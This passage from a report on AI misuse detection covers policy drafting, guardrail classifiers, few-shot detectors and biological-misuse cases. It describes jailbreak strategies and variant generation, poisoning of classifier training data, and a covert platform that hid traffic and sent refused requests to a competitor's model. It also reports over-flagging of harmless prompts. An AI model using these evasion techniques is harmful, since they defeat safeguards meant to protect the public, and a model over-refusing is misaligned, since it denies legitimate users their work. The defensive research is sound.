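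*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two ways to handle a rule that remains ambiguous. Drafters can refine the text, much as a government agency does, or limit how people may interpret it, much as courts do. One such limit would be to treat anything the rule doesn't mention as allowed. This could resolve many small disputes at once, but it would also permit harms that nobody thought to mention.

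### Classifiers that read the rule

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models that take a written policy and a piece of content and return a verdict and the reasoning behind it. Because the policy is part of the input, a drafter can change a sentence and immediately rerun every case. OpenAI recommends this approach when a harm is new or changing, or when there are too few examples to train a classifier. OpenAI uses an internal version, Safety Reasoner, and often starts with stricter policies when it launches a model, then adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

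OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model had to apply several policies to the same input. An answer counted as correct only if the model was right about every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was correct on 46.3% of inputs and the smaller one on 43.6%. Safety Reasoner reached 52.2%, and the original gpt-oss models about 32%.

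These figures probably understate the models' accuracy on individual policies. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would get all seven right on 48% of inputs. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies each input involved, so nobody outside the company can convert the results into accuracy per policy. On a public moderation test from 2022, both gpt-oss-safeguard models had an F1 score of 82.9.

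OpenAI also acknowledges that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can be more accurate, and suggests training one for more complex risks. A company with a new category has far fewer examples, so the comparison matters little for the first drafts.

Drafters can use the models' written reasoning to find unclear sentences in the rule, but they should check that reasoning against the rule itself. OpenAI warns that the reasoning may contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to apply. A drafter who trusted it could rewrite a sentence that had nothing to do with the error.

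### How wording changes a model's verdicts

In 2023, OpenAI listed sensitivity to fine differences in wording as an advantage of language models. Later research shows this sensitivity is also a problem, because rewording can change a model's verdict even if the meaning stays the same.

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Spotify in which GPT-4o-mini applied the same policies, written in different styles, to a dataset of 2,115 playlist requests. A version with altered punctuation and a more concise version had nearly identical accuracy, 78.90% and 78.97%, but led to different decisions on some requests. A drafter who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed these differences, even though they could determine whether a user's request was blocked.

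In the same study, policies organized with bullet points and sections did best, and wordy ones did worst. Adding facts and examples still improved accuracy on average, though the effect varied by category. Drafters should probably add borderline cases freely but keep each sentence short.

Small models can be much less stable. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 97% of harmless prompts on one benchmark under the original instructions and 49% under a paraphrase. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same change moved the rate only from 21% to 24%. The order of the answer options can matter too. In the same paper, swapping the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" raised the share of violations that Gemma-2-9B missed on an ethics benchmark from 6% to 46%.

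A model can also fail to change its verdict when the rule's meaning changes. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested how four models judged the same texts by three criteria: offensive wording, harmful intent and usable instructions for causing harm. The models often gave the same verdict under the intent and instructions criteria even when the correct answers differed. They also tended to flag mild or joking language and miss implicit hostility.

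High overall accuracy can hide a model's failure to catch harmful cases. On a set of online comments, GPT-5.2 was 91% accurate at judging intent but caught only 33% of the comments with harmful intent. The reference labels came from another model's scores, so the exact figures are uncertain. Drafters can check whether a model is applying their rule by reversing part of it, such as an exception for fiction, and seeing whether the verdicts on fiction reverse too. If they don't, the model is relying on its own idea of harm, and its agreement with the experts is weak evidence that the rule is clear.

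Examples in the prompt also need clear labels. In their work on illegal promotions, Wu and colleagues gave the Mistral model 32 example posts. When they removed the labels "benign" and "illicit" from those examples, the share of harmless posts it flagged rose from 8% to 42%. The model did worse than with no examples at all, apparently because the purpose of the examples was unclear without labels.

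In a separate test, Wu and colleagues replaced the label names with symbols such as 0 and 1. With fewer than 16 examples, meaningful names worked better. With 32 or more, symbols worked about as well for classifying posts as harmless or illegal, but meaningful names remained clearly better for sorting posts into many categories. A new category will usually have few examples at first, so a descriptive name is the safer choice. Drafters should also mix the harmless and illegal examples, because placing the illegal ones last made the model flag more harmless posts.

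In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) used this sensitivity to improve draft policies, with a method called Binocular Labeling. They wrote a policy and had Claude 3 Opus reword it as much as possible without changing its meaning. A labeling system based on GPT-4 then applied both versions to the same content. The team reviewed only the items that received different labels under the two versions, and revised the policy to remove the ambiguity. They repeated this until the F1 score between the two sets of labels exceeded 0.9.

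Reviewing only the cases where the two versions of the policy disagree saves a lot of reading, but both versions can give the same wrong label. If the original policy lacks an exemption for fiction, the reworded one will too, and nobody will review a novelist's request that both wrongly flag. Reviewing a random sample of the matching labels would catch some of these errors.

Another approach is to change the labels on past cases instead of rewording the rule. In *Case as Judge* (2026), a system finds past cases similar to a new one and decides by a vote of their labels, so the company changes its policy by relabeling those cases. This avoids the unexpected effects of rewording, but a new harm has few past cases to compare against, and users still need a written rule.

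### One rule in three drafts

The following example is an illustration, and the drafts and cases are invented. Suppose a company has seen something like the dating-app network described earlier and wants to prohibit selling AI personas to users as real people. Before they write anything, the drafters choose four cases and agree on the right answers:

- **Disclosed companion app (allow):** users learn at sign-up that every character is an AI, and one character says she is a nurse.
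- **Fiction (allow):** a novelist asks for a scene in which a character swears that she is human.
- **Customer service (allow):** a shop's assistant signs its messages "Emma" and admits to being an AI if a customer asks.
- **Paid dating chat (prohibit):** an app sells messages with AI personas that it advertises as real singles. Its terms of service mention "automated profiles" on the ninth page.

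The first draft is short: "Do not have the model claim to be human."

The second is about what people know: "Do not have the model talk with anyone who has not been told that it is an AI."

The third is longer: "Do not sell contact with an AI persona that users are led to believe is a real person. Advertising, profiles and the persona's own messages can all create this belief. A clear notice before payment prevents a violation, but a notice in the terms of service does not."

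| Case | Right answer | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed companion app | Allow | Prohibit | Allow | Allow |
| Fiction | Allow | Prohibit | Allow | Allow |
| Customer service | Allow | Unclear | Prohibit | Allow |
| Paid dating chat | Prohibit | Depends on the persona's words | Unclear | Prohibit |

The first draft wrongly flags the companion app and the novelist, where the model's words are false but nobody is deceived. The drafters therefore change the rule to test whether the user knows they are talking to an AI, instead of testing what the model says. The revised rule also covers a dating persona that never claims to be human and answers "Are you real?" with a joke.

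The second draft then prohibits Emma, because customers who don't ask are never told. The company may want a separate rule about disclosure in customer service, but Emma's customers are buying shoes and would pay the same price if they knew. The drafters therefore limit the rule to selling contact with the persona. The dating app's owner could still argue that the terms of service had told everyone, so the drafters also define when a notice counts.

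Draft 3 is a better rule than Draft 1, but it is harder for a model to apply. Draft 1 concerns words in the conversation, while Draft 3 depends on advertisements, payments and notices that may not appear there. Chakrabarti and colleagues excluded any criterion that required outside information or a judgment about whether a claim was true. That was reasonable for training a text classifier, but a company that followed the same principle here would end up with Draft 1.

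Palla and colleagues warn about this pressure on organizations to favor rules that models can process easily over rules that fit the problem. The drafters can resist this pressure by adding a third label, "cannot tell from the conversation", and listing the evidence an investigator should look for. A model could then flag instructions to deny being an AI, and a person could check how the app advertises itself.

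Before using the rule, the drafters should put it in a standard format. Chakrabarti and colleagues use one with a definition, a list of violations, a list of exceptions and some borderline examples. The first three cases would go in the list of exceptions, with the reason for each.

### Cases the drafters have not seen

Draft 3 gets all four cases right, but the drafters wrote it to do so. Even if the four had been a random sample of future cases, a perfect result would show only, with 95% confidence, that the rule gets no more than 53% of future cases wrong. With 30 cases, the limit would be about 10%. Hand-picked cases are even weaker evidence, so drafters should set some cases aside before they start drafting, preferably from different operators, and test the rule on them only at the end.

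In another invented case, a singer sells private messages to fans, but an AI writes them in her name. Draft 3 arguably permits this because the fans are right that she is a real person, even though they are wrong about who is writing. Changing "is a real person" to "is written by a real person" would make the rule cover this case.

In the other, a dating app uses AI personas to obtain intimate photos for blackmail. The app is free, so nothing is sold. The drafters could extend the rule to personas that obtain personal information, but this would prohibit Emma again, because she asks customers for their addresses. They might limit the extension to intimate images. They need to retest the rule on every earlier case after each change.

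A rule can also fit its first examples too closely by naming their incidental features. If the drafters had written "dating apps" into the definition, the rule would miss the same studio selling conversations with fake psychics. Investigators who know one operation well are probably the most likely to make this mistake, so someone who hasn't worked on the case should propose some of the tests.

Software can help find gaps in the rules. *Policy Maps* (2024) presents Policy Projector, a tool that displays examples of a model's behavior on a map. Users group the examples into concepts they define and write if-then rules for those concepts. In tests with 12 AI safety experts, the tool helped them explore behavior that no rule yet covered. But it can only display examples that someone has collected, so the blackmail app would not appear until a person imagined or encountered it.

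### Revisions at Anthropic and Sangfor

Anthropic changed its usage policy in August 2025 after finding that people were misusing its models for cyberattacks. It cited its March 2025 report on malicious use and the growing abilities of AI agents, which it said could lead to malware and abuse at scale. The revised policy added a separate section on compromising computers and networks, while still allowing security work such as looking for vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent. Like the exceptions for fiction and companion apps in the illustration, this one protects legitimate users whose requests can resemble misuse, since a security tester and an attacker may ask for the same code.

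The same revision also relaxed Anthropic's ban on all campaign and lobbying content. Anthropic now prohibits political uses that are deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that target voters and campaigns. The old rule was easier to apply, but it blocked legitimate political work.

Sangfor's change was narrower and easier to trace to a single misuse. Its guardrail did not cover gambling requests before the bank complained. Ming and colleagues report that an AI agent then turned the staff's description of the category into a guide for judging training examples, with the exceptions for education and warnings mentioned earlier. Sangfor keeps such guides in a library to reuse if the same problem returns.

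To teach the guardrail those exceptions, Sangfor generated harmless examples that were all about gambling too. If the harmless examples had been about other subjects, the guardrail could have passed by flagging every mention of gambling.

### Who should decide

Whether Emma may use a human name depends on what the company thinks it owes its users. A model can show that reviewers disagree about her, but a person has to decide and take responsibility for the decision.

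Experts in the relevant field can contribute knowledge that policy staff lack. In *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) observed 19 workshops in which nine mental-health experts helped OpenAI draft rules for its models. Many of the best suggestions came from reading realistic conversations, which led one expert to propose that a model ask how severe a person's dark thoughts were and how long they had lasted. But the experts had no model that followed their draft rules, so they couldn't see whether the rules worked, and they spent much of their time on wording.

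Feng and colleagues then built a shared editor in which experts could draft a rule and immediately see how a model behaved under it. They tried it with 22 experts in mental health and law. The editor led to more ideas absent from OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules than a simpler tool did. This is evidence of originality, but it doesn't show that the new rules would make users safer.

Engineers also make policy when they edit a prompt, sometimes without intending to. Palla and colleagues recommend keeping a history of every change to a prompt and the reason for it. Recording the version of the rule next to each label would also let a company find the labels that a revision had made obsolete before it trained a detector on them.

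People affected by the rule may disagree about it in ways that more expertise can't resolve. Oesterling and colleagues found that majority votes erased some groups' judgments about what was unsafe. A company can't adopt every group's view, but it can record which groups objected and why, then reconsider the rule if their complaints increase.

The people with the most at stake may have no contact with the AI company. The operator of a dating app is a paying customer who can complain about a strict rule, while the people who talk to the app's personas may not know which company's model they are using, or that they are using one. A policy team that hears only from customers will tend to write exceptions for operators. The team could consult consumer groups or former victims of romance scams, who would be more likely to notice that a disclosure on the ninth page doesn't protect users.

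## Building the first detector from few or no examples

A company can start looking for the new misuse the same day it writes a rule against it. It gives the rule to a general-purpose language model and asks whether each conversation breaks it. As examples come in, the company can add them to the prompt, use them to generate more, and eventually train a smaller and faster classifier.

### No examples: asking a general model

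In July 2025, general models seemed the better choice even for familiar harms. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared six general models with five specialized detectors on the market, using BELLS, a benchmark of 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 jailbreaks. They simply asked each general model whether a prompt was harmful.

GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.926 on a scale that combines detection and false alarms. The best specialized detector, NVIDIA's NeMo, ran on GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt and scored 0.820. All six general models ranked above NeMo, although the margins of error for the weakest of them overlapped with NeMo's.

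Checking prompts in a separate step is useful even when the same model checks and answers them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered about 30% of the prompts that it classified as harmful when asked to judge them, and Mistral Large answered more than half of those it classified as harmful.

The general models did worst where the rule was hard to infer from common sense. All six caught every prompt about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a category called "expert advice", they caught between 3% and 30%, while Meta's specialized Llama Guard 4 caught 47%. A general model can recognize that a nerve agent is dangerous, but it probably can't infer which kinds of advice a company prohibits. For a new category, the detector's prompt should therefore contain the rule.

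Specialized detectors have since caught up on familiar harms. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers. The table shows the system that caught the most plain harmful requests and the two that did not differ significantly from it in detection.

| System | Type | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
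| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Specialized | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 seconds |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 seconds |
| Ministral 3B | General | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 seconds |

Speed is therefore the main reason to prefer the specialized system. But the test used 11 well-known categories and left out borderline cases. On Sangfor's category of false territorial claims, which no public taxonomy covered, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of only 21.

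General models still had the advantage on jailbreaks. The median specialized detector flagged 50.4% of harmless requests in a jailbreak wrapper, compared with 14.2% for the median general model. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the jailbreaks but flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. Within a family of general models, newer or larger versions mostly raised fewer false alarms but rarely caught more attacks, so upgrading a model may not reduce the number of attacks it misses. The median general model also caught only 10% of harmful requests drawn as pictures made of text characters.

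These tests covered harm in general. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can apply a policy they have just read. It paired 1,000 conversations with policies of 16 to 33 rules on average, and the model had to list every broken rule and no others. GPT-5.5 got the whole list right in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when rules had exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts.

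A company with one new rule has an easier task than checking all 16. If errors were independent, getting all 16 rules right 54.0% of the time would mean about 96% accuracy on each rule, which is still too low for detecting rare misuse. If only a quarter of the errors were false alarms, the detector would wrongly flag about 1% of harmless conversations, or 10,000 a day for a company that handles a million daily.

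On policies with exceptions, asking about one rule at a time, together with its exceptions, raised the share of fully correct lists from 2.0% to 42.3% for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model and from 35.3% to 51.5% for GPT-5.5. The new rule should therefore probably have its own prompt instead of being added to a long policy.

Models often matched keywords without checking who was speaking, so they treated a claim that the chatbot had quoted or rejected as one it endorsed. They also applied an exception because of a single phrase when the rest of the conversation ruled it out. To reduce these mistakes, the prompt could ask the model to identify the speaker and quote the evidence for any exception before it gives a verdict.

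Cost is less of an obstacle than speed. At the prices in BELLS-O, checking a million short requests with gpt-oss-120b would cost about $64, and checking a million responses with GPT-5.2 would cost about $950. A company that can't delay every reply by a second could run the check afterwards and use the results to find accounts and collect examples.

### Examples of other harms only

A company usually has many labeled examples of older harms, and it can put some of them in the prompt. Wu and colleagues tested whether this helps with a harm that the examples don't include. They gave the Mistral model 64 example posts, half of them harmless, leaving out one category of illegal promotion at a time, and measured how many posts in the missing category the model caught. The table shows six of the 12 categories.

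| Category | No examples | Examples of other harms | Examples including this harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 90.1% | 95.5% | 94.6% |
| Fraud | 51.2% | 87.8% | 93.8% |
| Gambling | 59.9% | 67.1% | 80.4% |
| Money laundering | 84.9% | 76.0% | 91.2% |
| Surrogacy | 75.0% | 76.4% | 98.8% |
| Advertising | 72.6% | 62.7% | 91.8% |

Leaving out the target harm lowered performance by less than 6 percentage points for seven of the 12 categories and by 13 to 29 points for the other five. The largest drops were for surrogacy and for advertising, which covers search-engine manipulation and paid fake engagement. These can sound like ordinary business, which fits the earlier suggestion that classifiers tend to miss mundane-sounding harms. But performance also dropped by about 15 points each for weapons and money laundering, so sounding mundane can't be the whole explanation.

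Examples of other harms can make detection worse. Compared with a prompt that had no examples, they lowered detection of money laundering, advertising and pornography, perhaps because the model took the examples as a complete list of what to look for. Examples also raised the false-alarm rate on harmless posts from about 12% with no examples to 16% with a full set. A company should test the prompt with and without old examples before adding them to a new rule.

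These results may overstate performance on a harm that is new to the world. The model had probably read about gambling and surrogacy during its original training, even though the prompt left those categories out.

Once a company has some examples of the new harm, it can get better results by putting them in a prompt than by fine-tuning, which uses them to adjust the model itself. With 200 examples in the prompt, Mistral's F1 score was 94.3. With 280 examples, the best fine-tuned version scored 85.4 and flagged 30% of harmless posts. Fine-tuning needed 4,480 examples to reach 95.2.

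Choosing the examples most similar to each new post worked better than choosing at random, especially with eight or fewer examples. Shuffling the same eight examples changed the F1 score by about 5 points (one standard deviation), while shuffling 64 changed it by less than 1 point. A company with only a handful of examples could run the prompt with them in several orders and average the results.

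### One example: generating variants

A company can also train on very few examples if a model first generates variants of them. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, developed this approach for jailbreaks. A language model reads one successful jailbreak, summarizes the technique, and writes a new prompt that applies it to a different harmful request. The researchers made 1,000 such attempts for each technique, then tested five ways to use the results:

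- **Text patterns:** a model writes search patterns that match the jailbreaks but not harmless prompts.
- **Fine-tuning:** a guardrail trains on the jailbreaks and an equal number of harmless prompts.
- **Embeddings:** a simple classifier learns to separate the embeddings of jailbreaks from those of harmless prompts.
- **Examples in the prompt:** the guardrail sees the five known jailbreaks most similar to each new input.
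- **Reminders:** the system adds a sentence to the user's prompt that steers the model away from harmful answers.

These defenses were tested on six known jailbreak strategies, which ranged from encoding a request to approaching it gradually over several messages. Fine-tuning worked best. Given one example of each strategy, the fine-tuned guardrail cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate by a factor of more than 15 on altered versions of the strategies, which imitate attackers adapting to the defense. Text patterns also did well on the original strategies, but their effectiveness dropped much more on the altered ones.

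The variants accounted for much of the improvement. Across both kinds of attack, the average success rate against the fine-tuned guardrail was 12% without variants and about 1.3% with 1,000 attempts to write variants of each strategy. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less consistently.

Some variants changed the meaning of the original request. In one published example, a request for a bomb turned into a request for a device that would warn a community of an emergency. If a company labels a variant like this as harmful, the guardrail learns to block a harmless request, so each variant needs its own check.

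The results are strong evidence that a company can respond quickly to a new form of a known harm. They are much weaker evidence that it can do so for a new harm, because existing judges already recognized everything requested as dangerous. The approach also assumes that the company will notice a successful jailbreak afterwards. Peng and colleagues accept that it suits misuse where each failure does limited damage, since at least one attack has to succeed before the company can respond. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used the approach in its safeguards.

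### Thirty examples: Sangfor's update system

Sangfor's system handles new harms as well as new jailbreaks. It starts with the short report and the 30 or more examples that staff prepare when they confirm a threat. Software then generates about 4,000 conversations, half harmful and half harmless. For most threats, the conversations are split evenly between Chinese and English. Three language models write them, partly because any one model would refuse some of the requests.

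For a jailbreak, a model works out rules for rewriting text in the jailbreak's style. It applies them to plain requests from a pool of more than 100,000 that staff have already labeled. The rules change only the wording, so each rewritten request keeps its label. Most of the harmless examples are everyday requests in the new style, so the guardrail learns that the style alone is not a violation.

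For a new harm, the models imitate the 30 examples and vary the details, for instance by changing poker to baccarat. The harmless examples stay on the same topic, and each differs from its harmful counterpart mainly in what the user wants.

The system then checks whether each record has the right format and whether its label fits the boundary in the report. A batch for a new jailbreak must also cover all ten of Sangfor's harm categories, and 20–30% of its harmless examples must lie close to the boundary. Software repairs whatever fails instead of starting again.

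Next, the system chooses which records to train on. The deployed guardrail classifies each record eight times, and a record counts as hard if any of those classifications is wrong or if the guardrail's average confidence is 0.8 or lower. The system keeps every hard record and adds a smaller number of easy ones so that the guardrail doesn't get worse at what it already does well. It adds half as many easy records as hard ones for the label that the guardrail handles better, and a quarter as many for the other label.

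In the gambling round, the guardrail's main mistake was letting harmful requests through. The published totals imply about 1,520 hard harmful records and 560 hard harmless ones. The system therefore added 380 easy harmful records and 280 easy harmless ones, for a total of 2,740. Ming and colleagues compared this selection method with other ways of choosing records.

| Records used for gambling | Number | Gambling requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
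|---|---|---|---|
| None (deployed guardrail) | 0 | 42.6% | 17.8% |
| Hard records only | 2,080 | 89.9% | 8.8% |
| Hard and easy, with the two rates swapped | 2,980 | 96.6% | 8.0% |
| Hard and easy, as designed | 2,740 | 98.9% | 1.5% |
| Everything | 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% |

The design caught seven more gambling requests out of 357 than training on everything did, and raised two fewer false alarms out of 399. On role-play jailbreaks, the two did equally well. The main benefit is probably the smaller training set. Each round retrains the guardrail from its original base model on all the records kept so far, so leaving out a record reduces the training in that round and every later one. Starting from the base also lets Sangfor discard a bad round without carrying its errors forward.

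The new guardrail then takes a release test:

| Result | What happens |
|---|---|
| F1 below 90 on the new threat | The system generates new data |
| F1 of at least 95, and no earlier threat loses more than 5 points | Sangfor releases the guardrail |
| Anything else | The guardrail gets extra training, which penalizes misses more than false alarms |

If a threat fails twice, staff take over. Two of the six rounds described in detail needed the extra training, which in one of them raised the score on role-play jailbreaks from 93.5 to 98.4.

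A typical round takes 16 hours: two for staff to confirm the threat and prepare the report, five to generate the data, three to check it and six to train. The extra training adds about eight hours. The same work took 40 to 90 hours by hand, because staff labeled a batch, trained the guardrail, studied its failures and repeated the process.

Between April and June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats. Sangfor's staff had previously managed three or four a month. After the last round, the scores for the six published threats were all at least 96. The score for gambling rose from 52.4 to 98.6, and the score for false territorial claims rose from 21.6 to 99.0. The guardrail's scores on six public benchmarks stayed about the same or rose slightly.

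Two of the authors work for Sangfor, which sells the guardrail, and the lead author was an intern there. The company has published its test sets, so others can try their guardrails on them, but the count of 14 depends on Sangfor's own release test. The test sets draw heavily on the old guardrail's mistakes. The new scores therefore show that the updates fixed those mistakes, but they are weaker evidence about false alarms in everyday traffic, where the new guardrail may make different mistakes.

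Developers can add a specialist detector for each new threat instead of retraining one guardrail to cover them all. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen et al., 2026) describes a design in which a router sends each conversation to one of these specialists. Adding a detector leaves the older ones unchanged, so they can't get worse. But the router also has to recognize the new threat, or it won't send those conversations to the new detector.

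### Setting a threshold with few harmful examples

A trained detector usually gives each conversation a score, and the company has to choose the threshold at which a conversation is flagged. Thirty harmful examples are too few to determine that threshold, but harmless conversations are plentiful, so the company can decide how many flags it can handle and set the threshold to produce that number.

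Suppose reviewers can read 200 flagged conversations a day out of a million, or 0.02%. The company scores 10,000 random recent conversations and sets the threshold so that two exceed it. Two is a small count, so the true number of flags could plausibly be from about 25 to 720 a day. If the company instead scores 100,000 and sets the threshold so that 20 exceed it, the range narrows to about 120 to 310.

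When the misuse is rare, the company doesn't need to label the whole sample, because nearly all of it will be harmless. But someone should read the few highest-scoring conversations, since they may be examples of the misuse. If the company counted real misuse as false alarms, it would set the threshold too high and miss similar cases.

After retraining their guardrail, Peng and colleagues adjusted its threshold so that the system refused as many requests in the training data as before. This is a sensible way to tell a better detector from one that just blocks more, but refusals still rose slightly on other harmless requests. As with novelty scores, setting the threshold on recent traffic would make it more accurate.

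### Holding back real cases for the test

The company also needs real harmful examples to estimate how much the detector misses. If it holds back ten of its 30 and the detector catches all ten, the detector could still be missing up to 26% of cases, with 95% confidence. Holding back 20 and catching them all would lower that limit to 14%, but leave only ten examples to generate variants from. For a jailbreak, one example may be enough to generate variants, so the company can hold back most of its examples. A new harm with many forms probably needs more examples for training.

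Another option is to use every example for both training and testing, but never for both with the same detector. If the examples come from five operators, the company can train five detectors, each time leaving out one operator's cases and testing on them. It must also leave out all the variants generated from those cases, or the detector will train on near copies of its test cases.

Retesting until the detector passes can also produce a misleading result. A detector that catches 85% of cases has about a 20% chance of catching all ten in a test. With a second test on ten new cases, the chance of at least one perfect score rises to 35%. If the company reuses the same ten, it may also tune the detector to them. It should set aside a few cases that nobody uses until the final version is ready.

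A company without real examples can generate thousands of synthetic ones, but these may test whether the detector recognizes the generator's style. Waibl and colleagues noticed this problem when a small Mistral model caught 97% of harmful requests and led their benchmark by a wide margin, because an uncensored Mistral model had written some of the test. After they had a different model paraphrase the 380 synthetic requests, the small model's detection rate fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. The other 720 harmful requests stayed the same, so detection on the paraphrased ones must have fallen by about 9 percentage points.

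Public test sets have a related problem, because a detector may have trained on them. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrails on 1,445 prompts. The best, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of the prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests that prior exposure to the benchmarks inflated the first figure. That may explain only part of the gap, since Qwen3Guard did very well in BELLS-O, where most requests were newly written. The new prompts in Young's test may also have used harder attacks.

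*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which one detector had a perfect F1 score on a test set that overlapped with public data and zero on 200 unseen prompts. A company would probably notice a complete failure soon after release. A detector that catches half of the new misuse is more dangerous in this respect, because it raises enough true alarms to appear to work.

People should also try to get past the detector before and after its release. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which draws on experience with deployed classifiers, warns that teams relying only on synthetic tests can overfit their detector to a limited set of cases, and recommends regular attacks by human testers. Human testers are especially useful for a new category because they can try forms of the misuse that appear in neither the 30 examples nor the variants.

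### Mistaking the topic for the intent

A detector with little training data often learns whatever most easily separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones. This may be the topic or style instead of the harm, as with the jailbreak detectors that flagged harmless requests in a jailbreak wrapper.

A test with matched pairs will reveal this problem even when overall accuracy hides it. Suppose testers write 50 gambling requests that break the rule and pair each with a similar one that doesn't, such as a question about how to quit. A detector that flags every mention of gambling classifies half of the 100 requests correctly, but it never gets both requests in a pair right.

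If many of the harmless examples state a research purpose, the detector may make the opposite mistake and learn that the word "research" makes a request acceptable. To guard against this, Sangfor separately checks records labeled harmless for betting advice presented as neutral analysis. Testers could also add a false research purpose to known harmful requests and see whether the detector still catches them.

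### Poisoned examples, rare languages and long conversations

Generating variants can multiply the effect of a bad example. Huang and colleagues found that poisoning about 1% of the training data can make a rapidly updated classifier fail badly. A company with only a few examples can confirm each threat, as Sangfor's staff do, check which accounts the examples came from, and avoid relying on a single source.

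Sangfor's system failed to resolve only one threat, an attack in a language with little training data. The models that generate examples write poorly in such languages, so the examples were poor, and staff took over after two failures. Waibl and colleagues had similar trouble when they translated 720 requests into such languages. After five attempts each, 74 translations still failed the quality check. People who speak the language may have to write the first examples, and a company can't assume that a detector tested in Chinese and English will work in Yoruba.

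Sangfor's system also handles only single requests or single exchanges, because most of its customers' traffic has that form. Neither version of BELLS tests multi-turn conversations. A company could train a detector on longer conversations, but it would need more examples because the harm might appear at any point and take many forms.

A rule like the one on AI personas in paid dating apps depends on evidence outside the conversation, so longer conversations still wouldn't solve the problem. The company would need labeled operators instead, and it might have to build its first detector after seeing only one.

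## Biological queries, where intent is hidden and examples are scarce

Every step so far requires a company to find some cases, agree on which are harmful and use them to train or test a detector. All of this is harder in biology. Requests that could help someone build a biological weapon are usually too rare to form a cluster in a tool like Clio, and a single one could matter more than thousands of scams, so a company may not be able to wait for 30 examples.

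Legitimate scientists ask many of the same questions as someone building a weapon. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The scientists who developed captopril, a blood-pressure drug, first isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

Realistic biological examples are also dangerous to write. Sangfor could use three models to generate thousands of gambling requests because a leaked list of betting questions would do little damage. A realistic list of questions about making a virus more dangerous could help someone plan the work, so a company has to limit who writes, reads and shares it. Reviewers need enough expertise to recognize a dangerous request written in technical language.

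Anthropic started from written rules when it retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in the summer of 2026. It described the permitted uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and developed new training data from the rules. This approach reduces the need for real cases in training, but a company still needs some to find out what the classifier misses.

### Why the text of a request is not enough

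Suppose 10,000 scientists send the same question about a virus, and one of them wants to build a weapon. The odds that a given sender is harmful are 1 to 9,999. New evidence changes those odds according to how much more common it is among harmful senders:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | harmful) / P(evidence | legitimate)

If both kinds of sender would use the same words, the two probabilities are equal and the odds stay at 1 to 9,999. A better classifier can't fix this, because given only the text, it has to block all 10,000 senders or none of them.

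Information about the sender can help. Suppose an account has three suspicious features, each 20 times as common among harmful senders as among legitimate ones. If the features are independent, the odds of harm rise by a factor of 8,000 and the probability reaches about 44%, which is high enough to justify an investigation.

But the features often have the same cause. A scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve may use a reseller, a disguised connection and a throwaway email address just to reach Claude. The three features are then closer to one piece of evidence than three, and the probability is only about 0.2%.

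Sometimes even the user doesn't know what the work is for. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat program employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Anthropic argues that people who state a harmful purpose openly are often less sophisticated, so the examples that are easiest to label may be the least useful for training a classifier to detect the most capable actors.

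### Five cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. The company says it knows of no other company that had published such evidence. It withholds the names of the institutions and countries and most of the technical detail. It also says it does not assert that the scientists intended harm.

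| Research | What Claude did | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application on chikungunya virus | Later edited other material from the project | Blocked every request about the application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped plan studies and analyze data | Kept the work on weaker models |
| Grant application on orthopoxviruses | Drafted the whole application | Allowed it |
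| Venom molecules | Helped build a catalogue and design software | Allowed most of it |
| Redesigned toxins | Helped with the research and progress reports | Allowed most of it |

The first case began in May 2026 with the blocked grant application mentioned earlier. The applicant wanted to give the chikungunya virus new or enhanced properties, which is known as gain-of-function research. This mosquito-borne virus causes fever and severe pain that can last for months. It circulates naturally, so investigators would struggle to tell a deliberate release from a natural outbreak. The researchers appeared from the application to be civilians, but they were going to work at a military institute.

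The request led investigators to a covert platform that gave dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a zero data retention service to hide the scientists' conversations. Its developers did their own work outside that service, through resellers and fake accounts, which probably helped investigators see what they were building. One feature redirected requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them.

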